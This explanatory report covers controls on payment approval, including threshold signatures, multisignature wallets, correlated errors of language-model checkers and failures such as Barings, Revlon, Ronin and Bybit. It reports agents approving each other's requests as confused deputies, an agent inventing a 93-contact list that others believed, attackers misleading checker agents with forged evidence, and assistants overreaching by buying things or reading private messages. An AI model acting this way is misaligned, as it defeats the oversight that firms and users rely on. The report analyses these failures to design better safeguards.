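Shamir's signing device briefly holds the whole key. He argued that the device needed no protection from inspection because it stores no secrets, but someone who tampers with it could copy the key then. Modern threshold schemes produce the signature without ever assembling the key.

This works well with Schnorr signatures, a common type, because the final step uses only multiplication and addition. The signer picks a random number *k*, called a nonce, and publishes a value computed from *k* that doesn't reveal *k*. Everyone can then compute a number *c*, the challenge, from that value, the public key and the message. The signer completes the signature by computing *z* = *k* + *c* × *s*, where *s* is the private key.

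Suppose the challenge is 3, Ana has the treasury's part, 17, and Dee has the control part, 25. Their calculations, again modulo 101, are:

| | Nonce | Part of the key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 17 | 10 + 3 × 17 = 61 |
| Dee | 30 | 25 | 30 + 3 × 25 = 105, or 4 |
| Sum of their results | | | 65 |
| One signer with the whole key | 40 | 42 | 40 + 3 × 42 = 166, or 65 |

Ana and Dee have produced the same number that a single signer would have, but neither revealed her part and nobody computed 42. They must never use a nonce twice. If Ana used 10 again when the challenge was 4, her result would be 78, and anyone who subtracted 61 from it would learn that her part is 17.

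This toy version would not be safe in practice. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one that addresses known forgery attacks on earlier schemes. People often call it the FROST standard, or RFC 9591, although the document describes itself as informational and not a standard. It works in two rounds:

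1. Each signer creates two nonces and sends the coordinator, usually a server, a public commitment to each.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks them, computes a signature share and deletes the nonces.

The coordinator then adds the signature shares together. It never holds a secret, and a dishonest coordinator can't forge a signature unless a threshold number of signers are dishonest too. The combined signature passes the same check as one person's signature, so a recipient that already accepts that signature type doesn't need new software.

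FROST shares the key by Shamir's method, so it enforces how many people sign but not which roles they hold. The sum in the table suggests that a compartmented key could also produce a single signature, but FROST doesn't specify how to do this safely, and a firm shouldn't invent its own protocol. It would do better to create separate keys for the two roles and require a signature from each role. The three treasurers could share one key through FROST so that any two of them can sign, while Dee and Eli each use an ordinary key.

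When a treasurer leaves, the others can change their shares without changing the key. Shamir's method draws a new line through the same secret. If the treasury's part stays at 17 but the line becomes 17 + 9*x*, Ana's share changes from 22 to 26 and Ben's from 27 to 35. Chen, who has left, still has 32. If he combines it with Ana's new share, he gets (3 × 26 − 32) ÷ 2 = 23, which is wrong. But with her old share he still gets (3 × 22 − 32) ÷ 2 = 17. The firm is safe only if the people who stay destroy their old shares, which is hard to prove. If it can't be sure they have, it should create a new key.

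### Finding out who signed

A single signature makes it harder to investigate a bad payment. Suppose any two treasurers can sign with the treasury's key, and two of them approve a $250,000 payment to a thief. The signature shows that the treasury's key was used, but not which two treasurers used it.

If a FROST signature turns out to be invalid, the coordinator can identify the signer who disrupted it by checking each signature share against the public key for that signer's key share. This check doesn't work on a signer who refuses to respond, so other software has to detect when that happens. After a successful signing, the coordinator knows who took part, but a bank or auditor who sees only the finished signature can't tell. They have to rely on the coordinator's log, which Fay may be able to edit.

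The firm's simplest remedy is to have each approver also sign the transaction digest with her own key, and to keep those signatures in an archive where Fay can't delete them. Anyone who can read the archive can then see who approved each transaction.

A threshold signature can also identify the signers only to an auditor. Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed such a scheme in 2022. Roughly, the person who combines the signature shares attaches an encrypted record of who signed, along with a proof that the record lists enough signers. Only an auditor with a tracing key can read the record. This suits a firm that wants to hide its approvers' identities from the public but still hold them responsible. But recipients need software that can verify this type of signature, so a bank or blockchain that accepts only ordinary signatures would reject it.

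Like reconciliation, though, identifying the signers only reveals a breach of the role rule after the money has gone.

### Roles in a digital-currency wallet

Multisignature wallets can enforce roles before the money moves. On Bitcoin, the owner of some coins attaches a spending condition to them, and the network refuses any payment that doesn't meet it. The usual condition for five approvers accepts any two of their keys. In a notation that wallet software can translate into Bitcoin's own instructions, the role rule is:

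```
and(
  thresh(1, pk(ANA), pk(BEN), pk(CHEN)),
  thresh(1, pk(DEE), pk(ELI))
)
```

Here `pk` stands for a signature by the named person's key, and `thresh(1, ...)` means at least one from the list. The network checks this condition for every payment, so even the firm's administrator can't switch it off. The condition doesn't depend on the amount or the payee, so it applies equally to a $50 refund. The firm could keep most of its money under this condition and a small balance under a looser one for routine payments.

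The condition is also hard to change. If Dee and Eli both lose their keys, the money is stuck for good. To prevent this, firms often add a fallback that takes effect after a delay, such as allowing any three of the five keys to sign after 90 days. But the delay normally runs from the day the coins arrived, not from the day the controllers disappeared, so the three treasurers can spend any coins that have sat in the wallet for more than 90 days without a controller. To keep the role rule in force, the firm would have to move its coins to a fresh address every few weeks.

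Other blockchains, such as Ethereum, let a firm keep its money in a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the network and releases the money under its own rules. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, notes that programmable accounts of this kind separate the right to authorise a payment from ownership of a key. Even so, many contract wallets, including the widely used Safe, have only a list of owners and the number who must approve. The firm can still get a role rule from them, because one contract wallet can be an owner of another:

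| Wallet | Owners | Approvals required |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury wallet | Ana, Ben, Chen | 1 |
| Control wallet | Dee, Eli | 1 |
| Main wallet, with the money | Treasury wallet, control wallet | 2 |

Each wallet only counts approvals, but the main wallet can't pay until one treasurer and one controller have approved, which gives the six permitted pairs. When Dee leaves, Eli can replace her key in the control wallet without moving the money.

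One approval is also enough to change a small wallet's owners, so Ana could remove Ben and Chen from the treasury wallet. She still couldn't pay anyone without a controller, but she could block every payment until the firm met her demands. If the treasury wallet required two approvals, she couldn't do this alone, but every payment would then need two treasurers. The firm could instead install an add-on program to control changes of owner. It would have to review that program carefully, because Safe's add-ons, called modules, can move money without any owner's signature.

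### Authority to approve and power to sign

In all these wallets, the people who approve a payment also have the keys. Large organisations often separate approval from signing and store the key in shares on several machines. Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026), executives of the company behind *Provable Compliance*, argue in *ChainIT Transaction Truth* that the officers with authority must then approve a payment and enough of the machines must sign it. These are separate conditions, because the officers may have no share of the key and the machines have no authority to decide what the firm should pay.

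Suppose the firm splits its key among three servers, any two of which can sign. The $250,000 payment can't go out while two servers are down, even if Ana and Dee have approved it, and it must also wait if only Ana has approved, even if all three servers are running. A wallet supplier that advertises "2-of-3 security" may be describing only the servers, so the firm should ask which people must approve and in what roles.

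The servers must therefore verify the approvals before they sign. In ChainIT's design, the wallet does this by checking the digest and the single-use credential described in *Provable Compliance*. Connolly and colleagues similarly recommend that signers validate each message instead of signing whatever they receive. ChainIT also runs the signing program in an enclave, an isolated part of a cloud server that can prove which software it is running. The company describes this wallet as an early version.

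The blockchain checks only the signature. If a thief takes over two of the three servers and makes them skip the approval check, the blockchain will accept a payment that neither Ana nor Dee has seen.

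## Can an AI agent fill one of the approving roles?

An AI agent can technically fill an approving role. If the firm gives it a key and lists it as a controller, a policy engine counts its signature exactly as it counts Dee's. Algithami surveys some systems in which agents only draft transactions and others in which they sign without a person. Whether the firm should count an agent's signature depends mostly on whether the agent would catch bad payments that the other approver misses.

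### Prepare, check or approve

The strictest position is that agents may prepare payments but never approve them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for designing business agents, takes this position. The model proposes an action, and software outside the model allows it, denies it or stops until a person approves. Jing cites a similar rule from the security organisation OWASP, which requires a policy engine or other ordinary software, never the model, to make access decisions.

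This position rests on evidence that language models approve dangerous operations easily and inconsistently. In the part of Jing's comparison that relied on an instruction to seek approval, three models each judged 150 cases five times. They allowed 78% of the dangerous operations, and one model treated the words "please execute this" as the approval. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71% of the time, even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable. The cases involved computer commands, not payments, but a firm would not accept this much inconsistency from a human controller approving invoices.

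A middle position lets agents check payments but requires a person to approve as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* takes this position for consequential actions, which it would pause for human review, and leaves low-risk, reversible ones to automated policy. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, splits some work between two agents so that neither can finish it alone, and reserves certain approvals for people. The firm would benefit because an agent can read all 60 pages of a supplier's contract for every payment and tell Dee that the bank account is in another country. If the agent misses this, Dee may still notice.

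The most permissive position is that agents may complete some approvals between themselves. Microsoft's guidance of December 2025, as Jing describes it, gives an example from financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. The main argument for this is the cost of human review. Suppose the firm's agent prepares 400 payments a day and a person needs five minutes to review each. Reviewing them all would take 33 hours a day, which is more than four full-time reviewers, and twice as many if two people must approve each payment. Human review also adds delay. An order the agent prepares on Friday evening waits until Monday, and by then the firm may have lost a discount or a delivery slot.

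This argument is good for small payments but weak for the $250,000 payment. If five minutes of Dee's time costs $10, having her review a $40 refund makes little sense, but her review is cheap protection against losing $250,000.

### What independence requires

Suppose the firm names one agent "treasurer" and another "controller" and lets them approve payments together. The names satisfy the role rule, but the agents may have almost everything else in common:

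| What the agents share | How one failure can produce both approvals |
|---|---|
| Model | Both misread the same contract clause in the same way |
| Instructions | If the author forgot to require a check, neither agent makes it |
| Data | One forged invoice misleads both |
| Operator | An administrator such as Fay can change both |
| Credentials | A thief who steals one login can approve as either |

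The last two are cases of common control, which affects human approvers as well. A shared model or shared instructions are more of a problem with agents, because two agents can be copies of one program. Ana and Ben are still two people, though they may have similar training and the same boss.

Agents that can call each other create a further problem. Jing quotes the cyber-risk company Kovrr, which observed that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". The preparing agent might tell the controller agent that Ana has reviewed the order and wants it approved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a confused deputy failure, in which an agent without a permission makes a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever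 instructs them. In some systems, the preparing agent could also launch a new agent, write its instructions and get its approval.

Shared files can have the same effect without any request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an incident from 2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models work together. While four of them were organising an event, one invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

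The firm's supplier record could mislead a checking agent in the same way, because the preparing agent copied the record's bank details from the invoice. The order and the record then match, even if both contain a thief's account number.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose a test that applies to both human and automated approvers. An approval counts as a second factor only if someone who has taken over the agent can't produce it, and only if it states exactly what it approves. They describe a design that sends a request to the user's phone, which the agent can't reach, but displays the agent's own description of the action. Like that user, a checking agent that reads only the preparing agent's summary can't check the description against the action itself.

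### Why correlation matters

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad payments. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bad payment 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If they tend to miss the same payments, the figure is higher. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation of *r* between their misses:

P(both miss) = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

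| Correlation, *r* | Bad payments that both miss | Of those one checker misses, share the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At *r* = 0.5, the second checker stops fewer than half of the bad payments that the first checker misses. At *r* = 1, it stops none of them, so two approvals protect the firm no better than one.

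More accurate checkers don't remove the problem. If two checkers each miss 1% of bad payments and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.01% of them. With a correlation of *r* = 0.5, both will miss about 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

### How alike language models err

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on a Stanford University leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions (13% expected by chance) and 60% of the time on the Stanford questions (33% expected by chance).

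Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So the firm can't assume that the best agents from two suppliers will make independent errors. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade the answers of others. The graders tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A checking agent could approve a preparing agent's mistake for the same reason.

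*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found still closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so all of them were wrong on about one in 60. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model were wrong half the time.

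These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They are not the *r* in the formula, which depends on how often both models are wrong about the same case. A checker can be wrong about a bad payment only by approving it, so two checkers that are both wrong always agree.

Kim and colleagues' test on job applications comes closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, the formula implies that 6.9% of bad payments would get past both checkers. But the correlation probably doesn't transfer well to payments, since judging a résumé is more subjective than checking a bank account. If the human rater was too harsh on someone, every model would appear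 to err in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

A firm could measure how often its own checkers make the same mistake by adapting a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), which uses difficult science questions. The method runs each model five times per question, because answers vary, and pairs every run of one model with every run of another. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. For two payment checkers that each miss 10%, that share would be about 5% if their errors were independent and 38% if their errors were correlated at *r* = 0.5.

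### The same model or the same invoice?

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested payment approval directly. Twelve automated checkers judged invented supplier payments, some of them fraudulent, while an attacker tried to mislead the checkers. Each checker paired one of four small language models with only one of three sources of evidence: the invoice e-mail, the company's supplier record or the supplier's web portal.

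In 99.9% of the main test's 3,120 attempted frauds, false evidence fooled the checkers that read it and no others. Sharing a source, but not sharing a model, predicted which checkers would approve the same fraud. Zanolini then tested three leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on a sample of the cases, though without fixing the analysis in advance. The models approved a fraud only when the source they read was false.

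The leaderboard results differ from this because they measure a different task. Exam questions test knowledge and reasoning, and models that learned from similar text make similar mistakes on them. Comparing an account number with a record is easy, so a capable model fails mainly when the record is wrong. The correlation between two agents' errors then depends on the evidence each one uses. If two good agents both rely on a forged invoice, the correlation is close to 1, even if they come from rival companies. It is much lower if one of them relies on a record that the forger couldn't access.

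How a firm combines the verdicts also matters. In the main test, which included correct payments the attacker was trying to stop, a rule that required approvals based on at least two sources blocked 0.9% of all correct payments. The best rule that counted or weighted votes blocked 7.4%, and both rules let through about 0.1% of the frauds. In an earlier trial, requiring all twelve checkers to approve blocked 98.5% of correct payments, because the attacker only had to persuade one to refuse.

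The two-source rule still failed a worst-case test that Zanolini had set in advance. One attack persuaded ten of the twelve checkers to reject correct payments, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. Adding an ordinary program that compared the order with the supplier record fixed the failure, because persuasion doesn't work on such a program.

One independent researcher ran these tests on synthetic payments whose details a checker could look up. The tests also assume that the request to pay is genuine. If a thief uses Ben's login to request a payment to a real supplier that the firm doesn't owe, all three sources may match the order.

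### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying AI agents and entrusting them with money. The standard would let approvals release money even when no person gives them at the time. It adds an underwriter, which charges a premium and in return promises to repay certain losses.

The standard treats a job differently if someone has to hand over money before they can check the result. Suppose the firm's agent hires an outside agent to convert $250,000 into euros and pay the supplier. The firm's agent is then the "assistant", and Ana is the human it acts for. The standard releases the $250,000 on this condition:

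```
assistant and (underwriter or human)
```

| Who has signed the release | Does the money go? |
|---|---|
| Assistant and human | Yes |
| Assistant and underwriter | Yes |
| Human and underwriter | No |
| Any one of them alone | No |

Hua and colleagues call this a 2-of-3 rule with the assistant as a mandatory signer. The assistant can block a payment that Ana and the underwriter both want. But if the assistant and the underwriter have signed, Ana can't block the payment just by withholding her signature. If the underwriter uses a pricing model to decide, both required signatures can come from software.

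Ana does have to sign before the release, either to pay the premium or, if the job goes ahead uninsured, to accept the full risk. Each signature refers to a digest of the agreement, which fixes the terms on which the money may be released. If the underwriter has refused the job, the release also needs her signature. An insured payment therefore goes through without her only at the last step, when nobody is required to show it to her again. Dee has no role under the rule, because the standard provides for one human on the firm's side.

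Hua and colleagues accept this because they believe no technical safeguard can rule out an agent's failure and would rather guarantee compensation. An underwriter that approves a bad job has to pay for it, which gives it a reason to assess the risk carefully. It can also demand collateral from the outside agent, which discourages unreliable agents from taking the job. The user decides whether this protection is worth the premium.

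The guarantee depends on the underwriter being able to pay claims. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs, using an illustrative average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only the expected cost of claims, 45% of users bought cover and insurance cut users' losses by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When it charged twice as much, it stayed solvent, but only 13% of users bought cover and losses fell by 24%.

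A more serious weakness for the firm is that an evaluator defines failure by comparing the result with the agreement. If the assistant copied a thief's account number from a forged invoice into the agreement, an outside agent that pays the thief has done what the agreement required, and the underwriter may owe nothing. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling agents' purchases, describes a similar gap, in which an agent can have valid authorisation and pay an honest merchant but still harm the user "because the agent asked for the wrong thing".

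### An agent as an extra check

The firm would gain most by adding a checking agent as a third approver rather than replacing Dee with it. A high-risk payment would then need approval from a treasurer, a controller and the agent. If the agent approved a bad payment, the firm would be no worse off than before, provided that Ana and Dee didn't review payments less carefully because they trusted it. If the agent replaced Dee, Ana would be the only safeguard whenever it missed a bad payment. The extra check will also stop some correct payments, so a refusal should send the order to a person with the agent's reasons instead of cancelling it.

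The checking agent needs evidence that the preparing agent didn't supply. For a new supplier, this could be the signed contract and the delivery note, which the checking agent should itself fetch from the controllers' archive. An ordinary program can compare the account numbers, and the checking agent can make judgments that the program can't, such as whether the invoice describes the services in the contract.

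The approving agent should also work without the preparing agent's explanation. When Zanolini hid the free-text note that came with each payment, the attacker's notes no longer had a reliable effect. The approving agent should give its verdict before it sees Ana's or Dee's, because models tend to drift towards an apparent majority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hiding other agents' answers for that reason. The preparing agent should not be able to use the approving agent's key or send it messages.

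The firm can test the result by giving both agents the same set of deliberately bad payments, in a copy of the system that can't send money. If each agent misses 10%, a set of 1,000 should produce about 10 joint misses if their errors are independent and about 55 if *r* = 0.5. A set of 20 is too small to distinguish these cases reliably, because the firm would expect about one joint miss at most. The test set should include forged documents as well as copying errors, because the agents' errors may be independent on one type while they miss the same payments on the other.

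### Who answers for the agent's approval?

Nobody can dismiss an agent or make it pay damages, so a person has to answer for what it approves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The agent shouldn't use its owner's login or a shared one. The paper also warns that harm can arise from many steps that each looked reasonable, so the firm should name the owner before anything goes wrong.

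An underwriter may repay the $250,000, but it can't explain to the firm's auditor why the firm approved the payment. The firm can't count on its bank either, because the bank may treat whatever the agent sends as the firm's own instruction.

The choice of owner also affects how the role rule applies. If Ana's department runs the preparing agent, Eli could own the checking agent. The checking agent's approval would then count as a controller's, so it couldn't replace a treasurer's. If Eli were also the controller approving the payment, the firm should count his approval and the agent's as one. He would need the authority to suspend the agent and to approve any change to its instructions, because otherwise he would be responsible for decisions that Fay could alter.

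## How often does a second approver stop a wrong payment?

Nobody has a reliable figure, because firms seldom record the payments that a second approver stops. If the approver notices a wrong account number, she rejects the order, somebody corrects it, and no court or regulator hears about it. If she misses it, the loss may lead to a lawsuit. The evidence therefore consists mostly of well-known failures, laboratory experiments and studies of double-checking in other fields, especially hospitals. The failures show how second approval can fail, but not how often it does.

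One near miss at Citigroup did become public. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that in April 2024 the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the payment was posted. Another Fortune article (2025) quotes the bank as saying that the error had no impact on it or its client.

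The first two employees had looked at the payment itself, but the third caught the error by looking at its effect on the accounts. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) mentions a report that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in one year. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from that figure without knowing how many errors the bank's checkers stopped.

### One man with both jobs

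Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, its head trader in Singapore, lost £827 million on unauthorised trades. Leeson was also the general manager there and ran the back office, which processes the paperwork for trades, so he could make a losing trade and then falsify the record of it. The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but the bank failed to act, according to the Chancellor's statement to the British Parliament on the official inquiry (Hansard, 1995).

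Separate roles might well have saved Barings. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the auditors did their review in August 1994. At the end of that year, the hidden losses were just over £200 million and the group had about £350 million of capital, so it could perhaps have survived if someone had found the losses then. Most of the losses came in the next two months.

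The new head of the back office would have needed a boss other than Leeson. Otherwise Leeson, as general manager, could have told the new head what to write and so controlled both roles.

Managers in London could also have stopped him, because they supplied most of the money that covered his losses, but they sent it without any independent check on his requests. They generally believed they were lending the money to clients, but the loans came to more than £300 million, against only about £31 million in collateral from those clients. A controller who compared the two figures would have had good reason to refuse the next request, even without knowing about the hidden trades.

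### Three people and one mistake

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them nearly $900 million, most of it loan principal. According to Judge Jesse Furman's judgment of February 2021, to pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's loan software as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required entries in three fields. The maker filled in only one, the checker agreed with him, and a senior manager approved the payment, believing the principal would stay inside the bank.

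These three already had separate roles. The maker and the checker worked in India for a contractor, Wipro, and the approver worked for Citibank in Delaware. But they all held the same false belief about the software and relied on the same screen. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without showing the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave.

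Requiring both a treasurer and a controller to approve the payment would have helped here only if one of them had looked at a different number. The total about to be sent was more than a hundred times the interest due. One approver would probably have been enough if the screen had shown the two amounts side by side.

Staff noticed the error the next day, too late to stop the transfers. According to the law firm Choate (2022), some lenders agreed to return about $385 million, but others refused to return their share, which came to more than $500 million. The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) explains that Judge Furman let them keep it based on a New York precedent about mistaken payments to lenders. The appeals court vacated his judgment in September 2022. All ten lenders settled that December, more than two years after the payment, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August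 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a case page with later updates.

### A forgotten permission

The Ronin bridge moved digital currency between Ethereum and the network behind Axie Infinity, an online game. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. In March 2022, thieves withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency, together worth roughly $600 million.

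The network's statement, *Community Alert: Ronin Validators Compromised* (2022), explains where the five signatures came from. Sky Mavis, the company that makes the game, ran four of the validators, so breaking into its systems gave the thieves four signatures. The fifth came from a validator that belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation of players and investors. In November 2021, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

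A rule that required signatures from Sky Mavis and one outside organisation would have failed, because the thieves could produce both. Requiring two outside organisations would have stopped them on that day, since they controlled only one outside key. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold from five signatures to eight, which also meant that more outsiders had to sign. Another forgotten permission could still weaken that rule. The firm in the example has the same problem if Dee lends Ana her key during a holiday and never replaces it.

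The theft also went unnoticed for six days, until a user complained that he couldn't withdraw his money. Someone who compared the bridge's balance with its obligations every evening would have found the gap on the first day, when investigators had a better chance of tracing the money.

### A false screen

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation attributed the theft to North Korea. The money was in a multisignature wallet, and all the required signers approved the transaction with their own keys.

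The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets. Ben Zhou, the exchange's chief executive and one of the signers, said on the day of the theft that the page had shown the correct address, but the message they signed changed the program controlling the wallet. That change let the thieves take the wallet's contents. Investigators later found that the thieves had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and had planted code targeting Bybit in Safe's website.

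A treasurer and a controller who both used that website would have seen the same false page. The transaction digest alone wouldn't have helped either, because the signatures matched the transaction the network carried out. The signers needed to read that transaction through software the thieves didn't control, such as a separate decoder that shows in words that the transaction would replace the wallet's controlling program. Bybit could also have required a different procedure for any transaction that changed the wallet itself, since the signers expected only a transfer.

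### Colleagues who were not there

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected fraud, but then joined a video conference with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said that everyone he saw was fake, and that the criminals had probably downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add voices. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25 million, and learned of the fraud when he later contacted head office. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim.

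Public accounts don't establish whether anyone else had to approve the transfers. A role rule could have helped, because the criminals would also have had to persuade someone in another department who had no contract or invoice for the supposed deal. But they had already imitated several people at once and could have invited a controller to the same call, which would leave Dee with the same false evidence as Ana.

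The useful second check in such a case is a phone call to the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. A firm that wants this protection also can't let executives waive the rule for secrecy or urgency, because a criminal imitating an executive will ask for such an exception.

### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have studied second checks more than banks have, because many hospitals require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before one of them gives it to a patient. The evidence that this prevents errors is limited. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. Of these, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies measured whether patients came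 to less harm.

An earlier review, *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012), found one randomised trial in a real hospital. There were 2.98 errors per thousand doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so the second nurse removed about 29% of the errors.

How often a double check catches an error depends heavily on the type of error. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors. One was a vial of the wrong drug, which a nurse could discover by reading the label. With a single check, 54% of the teams caught it, and with a double check all of them did. The other was a wrong dose for the patient's weight, which a nurse could discover only by redoing the calculation. Detection of that error was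 9% with a single check and 33% with a double check, though the trial was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

Payments have errors of both kinds. A misspelt supplier name is like the wrong vial, because the approver only has to look to spot it. An invoice that charges for 500 hours under a contract that caps them at 400 is like the wrong dose, because the approver has to check the figures. A second approver seems more likely to catch the misspelt name than the excess hours, unless the firm makes someone redo the calculation.

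Researchers also distinguish two ways of checking. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's result. In a joint or "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is five millilitres, agreed?" Most hospitals intend their rules to produce independent checks but get joint ones. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a joint check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

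Where the hospital required a double check, the researchers found no significant link between checking and errors. Where it was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. Nurses may check more carefully when they have their own reason to doubt something, but they may also have chosen to check different drugs or at quieter moments, and an observational study can't separate these explanations. The study also included too few independent checks to establish how well they work. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

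The hospital evidence applies only partly to payments. Nobody is trying to trick the nurse, and she has to act while the patient waits, whereas the firm can give Dee an hour and a separate set of documents. But if Ana messages her "all fine, just needs your click", Dee's review becomes the kind of joint check that did little at the children's hospital.

### Deferring to a machine

An approver who reviews an AI agent's work is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for evidence against it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this with students on a simulated flight task. Some students had only the instruments, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those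 without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, about 65% of the students followed the recommendation.

*Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss what an automated aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. This is the closest laboratory evidence to two approvers who both rely on an agent's summary, though the crew members shared a task and a screen and had no separate roles.

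Experience helps reviewers catch errors somewhat. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right 45% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%.

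A firm can still use automated advice, because good advice raises accuracy on most cases and a checker who ignored it would make other mistakes. In *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, a review of medical research, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) estimated that bad advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The firm should therefore worry most about advice that appears before the approver has looked at the payment. The agent's green "verified" label at the top of Dee's screen is such advice, and it will also appear when the invoice is forged.

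### Approving an AI agent's actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment that directly tested people's approvals of an AI agent's actions. The analysis covered 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assistant's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading private messages.

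One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Before the day began, each person in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The assistant followed those rules, and five harmless kinds of action ran without any rule.

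| | Person approves every action | Model reviews first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Time per request | 8 seconds | 12 seconds | 9 seconds |

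The times per request follow from Yan's totals, and the last one leaves out the half-minute or so that people spent writing rules.

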